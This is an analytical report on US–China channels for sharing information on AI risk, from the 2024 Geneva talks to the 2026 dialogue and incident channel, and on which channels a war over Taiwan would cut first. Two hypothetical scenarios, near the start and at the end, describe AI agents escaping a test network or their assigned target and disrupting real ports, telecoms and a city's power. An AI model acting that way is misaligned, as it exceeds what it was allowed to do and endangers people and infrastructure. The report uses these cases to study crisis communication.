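# US–China channels on AI risk, and which would fail first in a war

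## The channels and what each needs to keep working

The United States and China develop most of the world's leading artificial intelligence systems, and each plans its armed forces largely with the other in mind. Since about 2019, officials, scientists and think-tank researchers from the two countries have set up a loose collection of channels for exchanging information about AI accidents, misuse by criminals or terrorists, and military uses that could start or widen a war. Some are government talks and telephone lines, and others are private meetings or publicly available research. Most were set up by people who could count on visas, flights and working phones. A war, most plausibly over Taiwan, would cut off some of these within hours and others more slowly, so the channels would probably not all fail at once.

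### What a channel is for

Suppose an American company tells an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own) to find weaknesses in a test network. Because someone configured the test badly, the agent gets onto the open internet and starts looking for weaknesses in real systems, including those of a Chinese port and a regional telephone company. Some of them go down. Chinese engineers reading the logs see a skilled intrusion from American addresses, against infrastructure that a navy might want disabled before a blockade. They can't tell from the logs that nobody ordered it. The company may work out what happened within an hour or two, but Beijing has to choose a response based on the information it has.

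A message from Washington at that point could explain that the system had malfunctioned, list the addresses it was using and describe how to block it. That would help, but a government that really had launched an attack might send the same message. Chinese officials would have to weigh the warning against other things, such as whether they knew the caller and whether earlier warnings had been true, so much of an alert line's value comes from the routine meetings held before it is used.

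The governments have discussed something close to this invented example. In September 2026 Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026) reported plans for an emergency hotline and listed runaway agents among the main risks that the two sides wanted to understand in the same way. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that a new government dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, a slower exchange that can happen without an emergency.

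China has its own reasons to want this. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that when the American company Anthropic gave a limited release to Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, Chinese officials first suspected hype or a pretext for shutting China out. They then began to worry, she writes, that American firms could build such tools and withhold them while Chinese telecom and logistics networks remained vulnerable.

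R. David Edelman, who takes part in a long-running US–China dialogue on AI and national security, said in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that both countries fear AI-assisted hacking and biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups. It is easier for the two governments to share information about these groups than to explain their own conduct.

### Channels and commitments

A channel here means a standing or repeated way for people in the United States and China to exchange information about AI risk. A commitment is a stated undertaking, and it can hold or lapse without anyone meeting. The clearest commitment is the Lima statement of November 2024, in which Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It does not depend on an office or phone line that a war could cut off. But either government could quietly stop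 honouring it and the other might never find out, whereas an unanswered call would at least suggest that a phone line had failed.

A channel can also keep working while a commitment remains unsigned, as the US and Chinese militaries showed in the autumn of 2026. In September they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). In mid-November they were still negotiating it. Disagreements inside the US administration had slowed the work, according to Tserkovny's *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. Yet defence officials from both sides had held their annual crisis-communication talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual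 Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026).

Some recent agreements are less clear. After President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That is broader than the Lima statement, which covers only nuclear use, but it rests on one official's spoken account. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the same meeting produced an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but that term is very broad.

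### Official, semi-official and unofficial dialogue

Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. Official dialogue, or Track 1, takes place between governments. Semi-official dialogue, or Track 1.5, mixes officials with private experts, and the officials usually attend in a personal capacity so that nothing they say binds anyone. Unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, has only private experts, many of them former officials.

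Talks between private experts are useful, according to former US official Edelman, because the experts can try out ideas while both governments remain free to deny any connection with the results. In the conversation, which Brookings published, Edelman added that people in government rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion on one subject, but did not claim that outsiders have better access than diplomats. Private experts can't order a military unit to stand down or promise that their government will, which limits what these talks can achieve.

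In wartime, a government that refused to be seen talking to its enemy might still let a few professors meet in a neutral country, because it could deny involvement. But because the professors would be distant from power, either government would find it hard to know whether the other side's reassurances meant anything.

Unofficial dialogues are also less independent of government on the Chinese side. The Brookings Institution is a private think tank, but its partner in the dialogue, Tsinghua University, is a state university, and Chinese academics generally need their employer's approval to travel abroad for such meetings. Even an unofficial meeting can therefore depend on a decision by the Chinese state.

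### The inventory in December 2026

Nine channels and one commitment linked the two countries on AI risk in December 2026. The newest channels are a regular government dialogue on AI and a direct line for AI incidents, which the two governments announced in September after Trump and Xi agreed in May to resume official talks. Washington calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for the technology, and Beijing calls them the AI Dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quoted both official texts. This report uses "2026 AI dialogue" for both names. The first session took place that September as part of an existing round of trade negotiations, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

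Despite agreement on the incident line, neither government had said publicly as of mid-November who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*.

The leaders' hotline and the defence lines are much older and have no special connection with AI, but they are included here because either could carry a warning about an AI incident. The defence lines include regular talks on safety at sea and in the air, most recently in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

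| Link | Start | Participants | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 AI dialogue | Agreed May 2026; first session September 2026 | The two governments, within their trade consultations | Active; the leaders also discussed AI at Shenzhen in November, according to BigGo Finance |
| Incident channel | Agreed September 2026 | The two governments | Agreed; staffing and procedure not public in mid-November, according to EconoTimes |
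| Leaders' hotline | 1998 | The two presidents and their offices | In place; open to any subject |
| Defence lines | 1998 (maritime safety talks); 2008 (telephone link) | US Department of War and China's People's Liberation Army | Active; meetings in Washington and Shanghai in November; new memorandum still unsigned in mid-November |
| Lima statement (a commitment) | November 2024 | Biden and Xi | No meetings or staff attached; Bessent described a broader understanding in November 2026 |
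| International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) | October 2023 | Senior Chinese and Western AI scientists | Occasional meetings, by invitation |
| Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue | 2019 | Scholars and former officials | Active in its seventh year; leading members from both sides spoke together in Geneva in mid-2026 |
| Other think-tank dialogues | Various | Research institutes, sometimes with company staff or officials | Irregular, and often confidential |
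| Shared international assessments | 2024 (interim International AI Safety Report) | Scientists from many countries, including China and the United States | Periodic reports |
| Published papers and open models | No single date | Anyone able to read or download them | Continuous, with no agreement behind it |

The last row is a channel only in a loose sense, since the people at either end may never talk to each other. It is included because researchers in each country learn a good deal about AI risk from the other's papers and from open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and test.

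### Six dependencies

A dependency is something a channel needs in order to work. Six of them matter here:

- Permission is a government's approval, formal or tacit, for its officials or citizens to take part.
- Travel is the ability to bring people into one room, which takes visas, transport and a host country that both sides will enter.
- Money pays for staff, interpreters, flights and venues, and comes from governments for official talks and largely from institutions and donors for private ones.
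- Legal room is what remains lawful to say, share or pay for under each country's secrecy laws, export controls and sanctions (legal penalties on dealings with a country, body or person).
- Communications are the telephone circuits, internet connections, undersea cables and satellites that carry a message when people can't meet.
- Trusted individuals are particular people whose calls the other side will take and whose word it will give some weight.

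Channels differ in how much they need travel, communications and permission, and sometimes one can substitute for another. The Board of Trade, a new US–China trade body, held its first meeting by video on 13 November 2026, so it needed communications and permission but no travel (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). But scientists may be less willing to speak frankly about a sensitive failure over a video link that intelligence services could be recording.

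A channel can also fail because of problems in the larger forum it belongs to. The 2026 AI dialogue began within the trade consultations, so a breakdown over tariffs might stop it even if neither side had a complaint about AI. The trade truce in force at the Shenzhen meeting ran only to 10 January 2027, though BigGo Finance reported that the leaders had agreed to maintain it.

Trusted individuals are perhaps the hardest of the six to judge from outside. By Ng's account, Trump told Xi at Shenzhen that with the two of them in charge "we are never going to have a problem". Taken at face value, that means much depends on both men staying in office and on good terms. In ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, read the September agreements' emphasis on working-level contact and crisis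 procedures as an attempt to make the stability more durable than the leaders' personal diplomacy. Both readings could be true for now, because a working group can outlast a president but is unlikely, in these two systems, to keep meeting against a president's wishes.

### Three levels of conflict

A channel's fragility is how soon it would stop working once fighting began, judged by what it depends on. This varies with the scale of the fighting, so it helps to separate three levels.

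The mildest scenario is a crisis without fighting. Warships may shadow each other and governments may cancel meetings in protest, but commercial flights and the internet mostly carry on. Next comes limited fighting, such as a blockade or a clash lasting days or weeks, which both governments may still hope to stop. In a sustained war, that hope has faded or gone, and each side is organising its economy and laws around defeating the other. A channel that a government suspends in a crisis may resume within months, but one that loses its funding, legal basis and people in a long war may have to start again from nothing.

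Taiwan is the case analysts consider most often. China claims the self-governing island and has not ruled out taking it by force. The United States sells it arms while leaving open whether American forces would defend it. Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, chiefly at TSMC. Aidan Powers-Riggs of the Center for Strategic and International Studies argued in DigiChina's forum that the United States can't downgrade its support for the island without endangering its AI ambitions. Buying advanced chips from the American company Nvidia would also tie China's AI industry more closely to supply chains that run through Taiwan.

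That makes AI an especially awkward subject for talks during a war over Taiwan. In a war elsewhere, both sides might treat AI safety as a technical subject separate from the fighting. In a war over Taiwan, the supply of AI hardware would be one of the things at stake, so an official would find it harder to justify proposing talks about AI with the enemy.

### Survival and usefulness

A channel can survive a war and still be useless, so survival and usefulness need to be judged separately. A channel survives if people can still meet or messages can still get through. For the channel to be useful, messages must also arrive in time, reach someone with the power to act on them, and be believable to that person.

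Barring a general collapse of the internet, some Chinese and American research papers would keep reaching readers in the other country through any war, if only by way of third countries. But a duty officer in Beijing could not learn from a paper whether a port's computer failure that morning was an accident. Although the leaders' hotline is less likely to survive a war, one side could use it to put that question to someone able to answer it, provided that somebody picked up and the caller was prepared to believe the reply.

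The incident channel is hard to place on either count. If the governments never agree on what qualifies as a serious incident, the line might stay connected throughout a war because neither side knew when to use it.

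## The government talks on AI, from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

The US and China held their first official talks on AI on a single day in Geneva in May 2024, and did not hold more for over two years. Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva meeting, but trade negotiators ran the 2026 talks, which affects how long the talks would last in a conflict.

### Geneva, May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to open government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. The two governments held the first round in Geneva on 14 May 2024. That round produced no joint statement, no shared project and no new rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, a newsletter post written two years later.

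Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department jointly led the American side. Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, with support from China's science and industry ministries, planning commission and internet regulator. Geopolitechs infers from this that Beijing saw the talks mostly as a way to steady the whole relationship, somewhat as it had used climate talks, while Washington saw them as a specialised channel for managing AI risks. If so, a civil meeting was already a useful result for Beijing, but it was less useful to Washington unless the Americans also learned how China tests its models.

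Both governments published polite readouts (summaries of the meeting). The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said that keeping lines of communication open on AI risk was part of managing competition responsibly. The Chinese called it "in-depth, professional, and constructive". Both signalled interest in meeting again.

At the meeting, American officials also raised the misuse of AI, including by China, which Geopolitechs takes to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights. Chinese officials objected strongly to American restrictions on their AI industry, including export controls on chips. These complaints can make each side doubt the other's motives. A Chinese official who believes the chip controls exist to hold China back has reason to suspect that American questions about the dangers of Chinese AI serve the same end, while an American official who hears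 about chips whenever the subject is safety may conclude that the Chinese came to bargain over something else. China also wanted the United Nations to have the central role in making AI rules, which the United States did not endorse.

Later in 2024 the governments agreed to hold a second round, but they never did. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, Geopolitechs writes, Washington was lukewarm about safety talks and negotiated with China mainly over chips and computing power. Trump's return can't be the whole explanation, because the Biden administration had eight months after Geneva to arrange another meeting. The two governments also had no standing body that would have returned to AI at its next session, so both had to agree again each time somebody proposed a second round.

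AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, another newsletter post, gives a more favorable account of the Geneva talks and credits them with leading to the Lima statement that November. The order of events is consistent with this, but the presidents might have agreed without the meeting. According to the newsletter, the two governments then held no formal discussion of AI risks until 2026.

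### The Beijing agreement

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, told reporters that the two presidents had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. The White House had made no formal announcement by then, and the American account came from television interviews, which Geopolitechs collected. Trump told Fox News that "we want to have some guardrails" but also said that competitors find it hard to propose guardrails to each other. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a best-practice protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

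This was an easier subject than the ones at Geneva because it concerned third parties, not China's own conduct. Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, seemed to want a wider agenda. According to AI Safety in China, he spoke before the summit of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off.

The same newsletter gathered the views of Chinese academics, who don't speak for the government but help to shape its debate. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic. She proposed smaller steps, such as technical exchanges on safety testing, exercises simulating AI accidents, agreed terms and a way to communicate about incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also favoured exchanging incident reports and testing methods, if the exchange was mutual. She wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into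 risk-assessment systems that the United States alone had defined. Two items on Xiao's list, the incident channel and the comparison of testing methods, later became official plans. Her essay may not have influenced those plans, but it suggests that they already had support among Chinese specialists.

Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks. Beijing never confirmed that timetable, and the first session came about eighteen weeks after Trump's visit. Meanwhile, each country's public heard that its own side was ahead. Bessent had told CNBC that the Chinese were substantially behind. In July, after Reuters reported plans for the dialogue, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, according to Asia Times. At a conference in Shanghai, China had just announced AI partnerships with 28 countries. These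 claims may have made the meeting easier to arrange, because a leader who can describe the talks as the other side's idea has less to defend at home.

### The September session

On 7 September an Agence France-Presse reporter asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry to confirm that the talks would take place in mid-September. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, said only that the two sides were in communication about AI, according to ifeng.com's *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？外交部回应* (2026).

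The session took place on Sunday 20 September, three days before Xi arrived in the United States for a state visit. Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, spoke for the American side. *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit* (Mueller, 2026) quotes Bessent describing a "very successful engagement with the Chinese on trade and AI". The officials discussed setting up a formal AI dialogue. Bessent also focused on creating the incident channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

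He Lifeng, the vice premier in charge of China's economic dealings with the United States, led the Chinese delegation. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive, almost the same words Chinese officials had used after Geneva. The commerce ministry's statement four days later, which Global Times carried, had only one sentence on the AI session. The rest covered tariffs, investment and the new trade bodies, which were the main business of this eighth round of trade consultations.

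The presidents met at the White House on 24 September. That morning, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China took the same position. Xi's public remarks don't fit that description very well. According to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026), Xi urged safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted curbs. The two governments then announced plans modest enough for both men, which set up conversations and placed no limit on what anyone could build.

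### Two texts with small differences

The White House released its account in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the evening of 25 September, Washington time. About six hours later, Chinese state media began to publish Beijing's version, which appears in full in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The two governments signed no joint text. The table takes the American wording from The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), which quoted the AI paragraph.

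| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| State of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The shared passages are so similar that officials must have negotiated them together. In both texts, the purpose of the dialogue is to exchange views on risks and benefits. Neither AI paragraph names a ministry, a head of delegation or a place.

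The White House said the two countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese text doesn't use it. Beijing's foreign ministry said only that it attached importance to Trump's new term and respected it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The disagreement looks harmless, since Trump objected that "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake, and both governments seem to mean the same technology. It is a small example of one government announcing an agreement that the other's text doesn't contain, and a larger one followed in November.

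The difference between "by" in the American text and "in" in the Chinese one matters a little more, because a meeting in October would have satisfied only the American text. The word "exchange" is looser still. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) refers to the "next round", which suggests a working session between delegations. The South Korean agency Yonhap, in a report carried by The Korea Times, thought the American wording pointed to the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen. On that reading, the governments could keep their promise without sending any AI specialists.

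CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit brought no major breakthrough, but analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. China soon called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked Mao when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She advised the reporter to ask the "competent department" (Wallstreetcn, *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应*, 2026), which in 2024 had been the Foreign Ministry itself.

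### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

On 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. Besides the comparison of testing methods, he expected the two sides to discuss ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and told the audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

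Six days later the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Trump and Xi still met three days later.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi had talked about AI and found that they shared a strong interest in it, and that "we think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails". He also admitted that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance, which relayed the interview. The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from Trump's description of the conversation and does not appear in the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In that account, Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, but Xinhua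 reports no agreement on AI.

Bessent gave a third version on 20 November. He made his most important claim, about humans and military decisions, in two forms within one CNBC interview, which AsiaOne carried from Reuters. He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions", and later that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. Only the first statement covers the thousands of small decisions in a modern battle, such as which incoming missile a ship should shoot at. Without a written text, nobody can say which statement Xi accepted, or whether he would recognise either.

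The safest conclusion is that the presidents discussed AI in general terms and that both favour human control. According to BigGo Finance, Trump also said that day that he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it, so "minimum" may have been the more important word in the phrase.

### Whether the November round took place

No source shows that the round due in November 2026 took place. EconoTimes still described the talks as due on 17 November. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor Reuters' report of Bessent's interview the next day mentions a session of the AI dialogue.

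Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), from the Chinese service of a Russian state outlet, could mislead readers. It announced on 11 November that the two countries had started a new round of AI dialogue, based on a speech Bessent gave the day before. Reuters, working from the prepared text of the speech, described a new dialogue that Shenzhen would advance, so Sputnik probably turned a new dialogue into a new round.

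The silence is some evidence that no second session took place. In September, Bessent and Xinhua both spoke publicly about the AI session within about a day, and both governments wanted the summit to look productive, so they had reason to publicize another. But officials could have met quietly in Shenzhen, or the governments may count the presidents' conversation as the promised "exchange". If neither happened, the dialogue missed its first deadline during an unusually friendly month. That would be a poor sign for its chances in a crisis, though delays of a few weeks are common in diplomacy and would not show that either side had abandoned the talks.

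### What the trade connection does for the talks

The talks now belong to the US Treasury and to He Lifeng's trade team. Two opposite conclusions about their durability seem reasonable.

The optimistic reading starts from the fact that the Geneva talks lapsed when there was no later meeting to attach them to. Trade officials meet regularly because there are always tariffs to settle, and they can discuss AI at the same meetings. The American fact sheet and the Chinese list both put the trade bodies among the summit's main results, and in the Chinese text the two presidents instruct their officials to carry out what the trade teams had agreed. Bessent and He also have direct access to the two leaders, while a mid-level diplomat with a good proposal on model testing might wait months for their attention.

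The talks have also survived considerable friction. Before Trump's trip to Beijing in May, the State Department sanctioned three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. The Treasury sanctioned Chinese refineries that had bought Iranian oil, and Beijing ordered companies not to comply. In a memo, the White House accused Chinese entities of stealing American AI on an industrial scale. The presidents still agreed to start the AI dialogue despite these disputes, which Axios lists in *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026).

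But both governments wanted a successful summit, and the trade connection becomes a weakness when one of them stops wanting the trade talks to succeed. In July, He Lifeng objected to recent American trade restrictions in a video call with Bessent, Global Times reported. The trade truce is also not secure beyond 10 January 2027. BigGo Finance reported an agreement to maintain it, but according to Reuters' account in AsiaOne, its fate depended on another Trump–Xi meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) names the chip curbs, the unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington as threats to the improvement in relations.

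A tariff dispute is more likely to push AI off the agenda, or make it something to bargain with, than to stop the negotiators from meeting, since they settle such disputes by meeting. China has wanted relief from chip controls since at least the Geneva talks, and in a trade forum its officials can ask for that in return for cooperation on safety. An American negotiator could hold back an exchange on testing methods until China bought more soybeans.

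A harder problem is that the Treasury also administers most American financial sanctions. If the two countries began fighting over Taiwan, Bessent's department would probably be preparing penalties against Chinese banks while it was supposed to be hosting talks with China about AI accidents. Foreign ministries have some practice with this double role, and often maintain limited contact with an enemy through a neutral country even after the embassies close. Trade teams have much less reason to do so, since a war removes most of the trade they exist to discuss.

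In a short clash, the same arrangement might help for a while. Bessent and He know each other and can reach their presidents quickly, so either leader might trust them to pass a message. But they would more likely talk about stopping the fighting than about testing AI models.

The trade connection probably makes the talks more likely to continue in peacetime but more likely to stop in a war. It revived them after a gap of more than two years. The evidence is thin, because the new arrangement has produced only one confirmed session and has not yet been through a serious breakdown.

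### What the talks cannot do without

The dialogue depends above all on the two leaders' approval. Bessent said in his November speech that the talks had begun on Trump's instruction, according to Sputnik, and the Chinese commerce ministry said that the consensus between the two presidents had guided the September consultations. Trump's view has shifted from wanting some guardrails in May, to wanting to leave matters exactly where they were in September, to calling minimum guardrails a good thing in November. The dialogue survived these changes because none of them was an order to stop. Xi seems steadier on AI, but in Shenzhen he also told Trump that the United States should "do the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid major disruption to the relationship. Chinese leaders have suspended official talks over Taiwan before, and nothing prevents them from suspending this dialogue too.

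The talks also depend on particular officials. Bessent, Greer and He are the ones named in public. If Bessent left the Treasury, the American side would lose the person who announced, led and explained the talks, and the September texts don't assign the job to a successor or even to the department. The talks also need specialists, since a treasury secretary can't compare methods for testing whether a model will help someone build a weapon. Neither government has said much about who these specialists are. Money is less of a worry because each government can pay for its own delegation.

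So far the talks have also needed people to travel. The one confirmed session happened because a Chinese delegation flew to the United States, and every announcement about the dialogue came from a presidential visit or the preparations for one. Bessent and He have spoken by video, so officials could discuss AI without travelling. But video carries a risk of eavesdropping and gives negotiators few chances to explain privately what a formal statement meant. The next obvious opportunity is Miami in December, which depends on Xi being willing to fly there.

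## The AI incident channel and the older hotlines

The 2026 AI dialogue depends on officials travelling to meet. The incident channel would need only a working connection and someone at each end who could pass a message to the right people, so in principle it could continue after visits stopped. In early December 2026, the channel was still little more than an intention. The older hotlines already exist, but China did not answer or use them in several past crises.

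### What the two governments agreed

Bessent proposed an AI incident channel to He Lifeng in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. Each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent presented the channel as a way to communicate, not a treaty. Greer said that chip export controls were not part of the talks. The Chinese officials did not say whether they accepted the proposal.

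By the end of that week, each government had reduced the idea to one sentence in its summary of Xi's visit. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that the two countries "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents", and the White House used almost the same words. Neither sentence mentions national security. In November, according to The Straits Times, Bessent said the line was for serious incidents but did not explain what would make one serious.

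Besides saying nothing about staffing, the texts don't define an incident, set a deadline for a warning or give the receiver anything to do.

Chinese commentators noticed the same gaps. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very tight in September, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November. The account's commentary, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, lists unsettled matters including which incidents a government must report, how soon, what information it must share and what happens if it fails to. It also raises the more basic problem that the two sides have not agreed on what a "major risk" is or which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control.

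There is no public sign that anyone has settled these points since. The November round may not have taken place, and Xinhua did not mention the channel in its account of the Shenzhen summit.

Some American specialists think the two governments could start before settling everything. At a Brookings event in October, Brookings fellow Kyle Chan suggested "selective sharing", in which each side would begin with limited information about incidents that worried it, including ones already in the news. Discussing public incidents would let the staff on each side get to know each other without giving away secrets. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace hoped the November talks would produce a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders, and Chan thought that feasible, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

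### The IAPS proposals

The most detailed public designs come from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. One of them, by Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, describes a standing forum with four functions:

1. agreeing on definitions and categories for AI risks and incidents
2. routinely exchanging information about risks, incidents and each country's own AI rules
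3. setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents
4. consulting after an incident to review what happened

A coordinating group would oversee subgroups of technical officials, company representatives and cybersecurity specialists, some of them military. Godek and Elmgren model their proposal on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, the basis of the two militaries' maritime safety talks. They argue from past cases that the United States and China can keep such talks going if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and each side gains something practical or strategic.

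The fourth function may matter more than it seems, because each side would learn from reviews whether the other's earlier warnings had been true. But a channel set up in 2026 has no track record yet, and building one would take several real incidents.

A second proposal, which Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh call provisional, deals with the line itself. Their paper, *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, defines an AI incident as a single event in which the malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour of an AI system endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a model that gradually becomes less accurate.

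Elmgren and Koh's IAPS definition and the American proposal of September would sometimes cover different incidents. If a faulty AI system shut down the hospitals in one Chinese province, that would meet the IAPS definition but might not be a national security event for anybody outside China. If a criminal group stole the trained parameters of a powerful American model but had not yet used them, Washington would certainly see a national security event, but nobody would be in immediate danger. Elmgren and Koh want the channel to cover theft by third parties, so they may have to interpret "endangers" broadly.

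They also propose three tiers of notification, which would set when a government uses the channel and how it works in each case. The scheme draws on distinctions made by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. It would presumably handle a note about last month's failure differently from a warning about an AI agent that was still spreading. Without tiers, staff at each end would either have to treat every message as an emergency or get used to treating none as one.

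IAPS and Yuyuan Tantian disagree about whether notification should be binding. Elmgren and Koh want a voluntary line with no enforceable commitments, and they prefer the word "notification" because "reporting" suggests a regulator. Yuyuan Tantian argues that the arrangement can't rest on verbal promises and needs some constraint on a government that fails to notify. A binding rule would be harder to negotiate, but a government that kept quiet about a serious incident would be breaking a commitment, and the other side could draw conclusions from that. Under a voluntary scheme, silence could mean that nothing had happened, that nobody had noticed or that somebody had decided not to call. In a war the difference would probably shrink, since neither government could punish the other for a missed notice in any way it wasn't already trying to.

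| Question | What the governments have announced | What others have suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Who staffs each end? | Nothing | Elmgren and Koh: the State Department and China's Foreign Ministry, each with technical support |
| What counts as an incident? | "AI incidents" or "SI incidents"; Bessent added that they should be serious | Elmgren and Koh: an event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response |
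| How fast must a warning go? | Nothing | Yuyuan Tantian: within an agreed time, not yet specified |
| What must a government do? | Nothing beyond setting up the channel | Elmgren and Koh: nothing enforceable; Yuyuan Tantian: notify, with some penalty for failing to |

Elmgren and Koh anticipate two objections. The first is that an American official might worry that China would demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. They answer that neither side can use the channel as leverage if both are equally afraid of AI incidents, and they see some signs of that. China's 2025 national emergency plan, for example, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The second objection is that neither country has a good domestic system for collecting reports of AI incidents, and a government can't pass on a warning it never received. They accept this but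 think waiting for such systems to mature would take too long.

### Leaving out attacks by states

The channel that Elmgren and Koh propose would cover shared risks, such as malfunctions, loss of control and misuse by non-state groups. They would send "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" elsewhere, and they don't want the line used to argue about who was responsible. This makes sense in peacetime, because the United States and China accuse each other of hacking all the time, and the people answering the line would soon stop taking it seriously if it carried every accusation.

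In a war between the two countries, the exclusion could defeat most of the channel's purpose, because someone has to decide whether a state was behind an incident. The receiver can't tell from the logs, as with the Chinese port in the earlier example, and during a war will probably blame the enemy's armed forces. If the receiver decides, the channel is closed to the accidents that look most like attacks. Letting the sender decide would keep the channel open, but an attacker could then use it to pass off a real operation as an accident.

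The word "clearly" means that an incident with an uncertain cause would still qualify. But during fighting at sea, analysts who would spend weeks on attribution in peacetime might spend only a few hours on it, or skip it entirely.

Some incidents would also be partly deliberate. Suppose the American military launches an AI agent against the computers of a Chinese naval base, and the agent spreads to the power supply of a nearby city and causes a blackout. The exclusion seems to apply because a state ordered the attack, but the blackout is also a malfunction with unintended effects, which the channel exists to report. American officers might want to tell China how to stop the agent, if only to avoid retaliation against an American city, but under the IAPS rule they would need another line.

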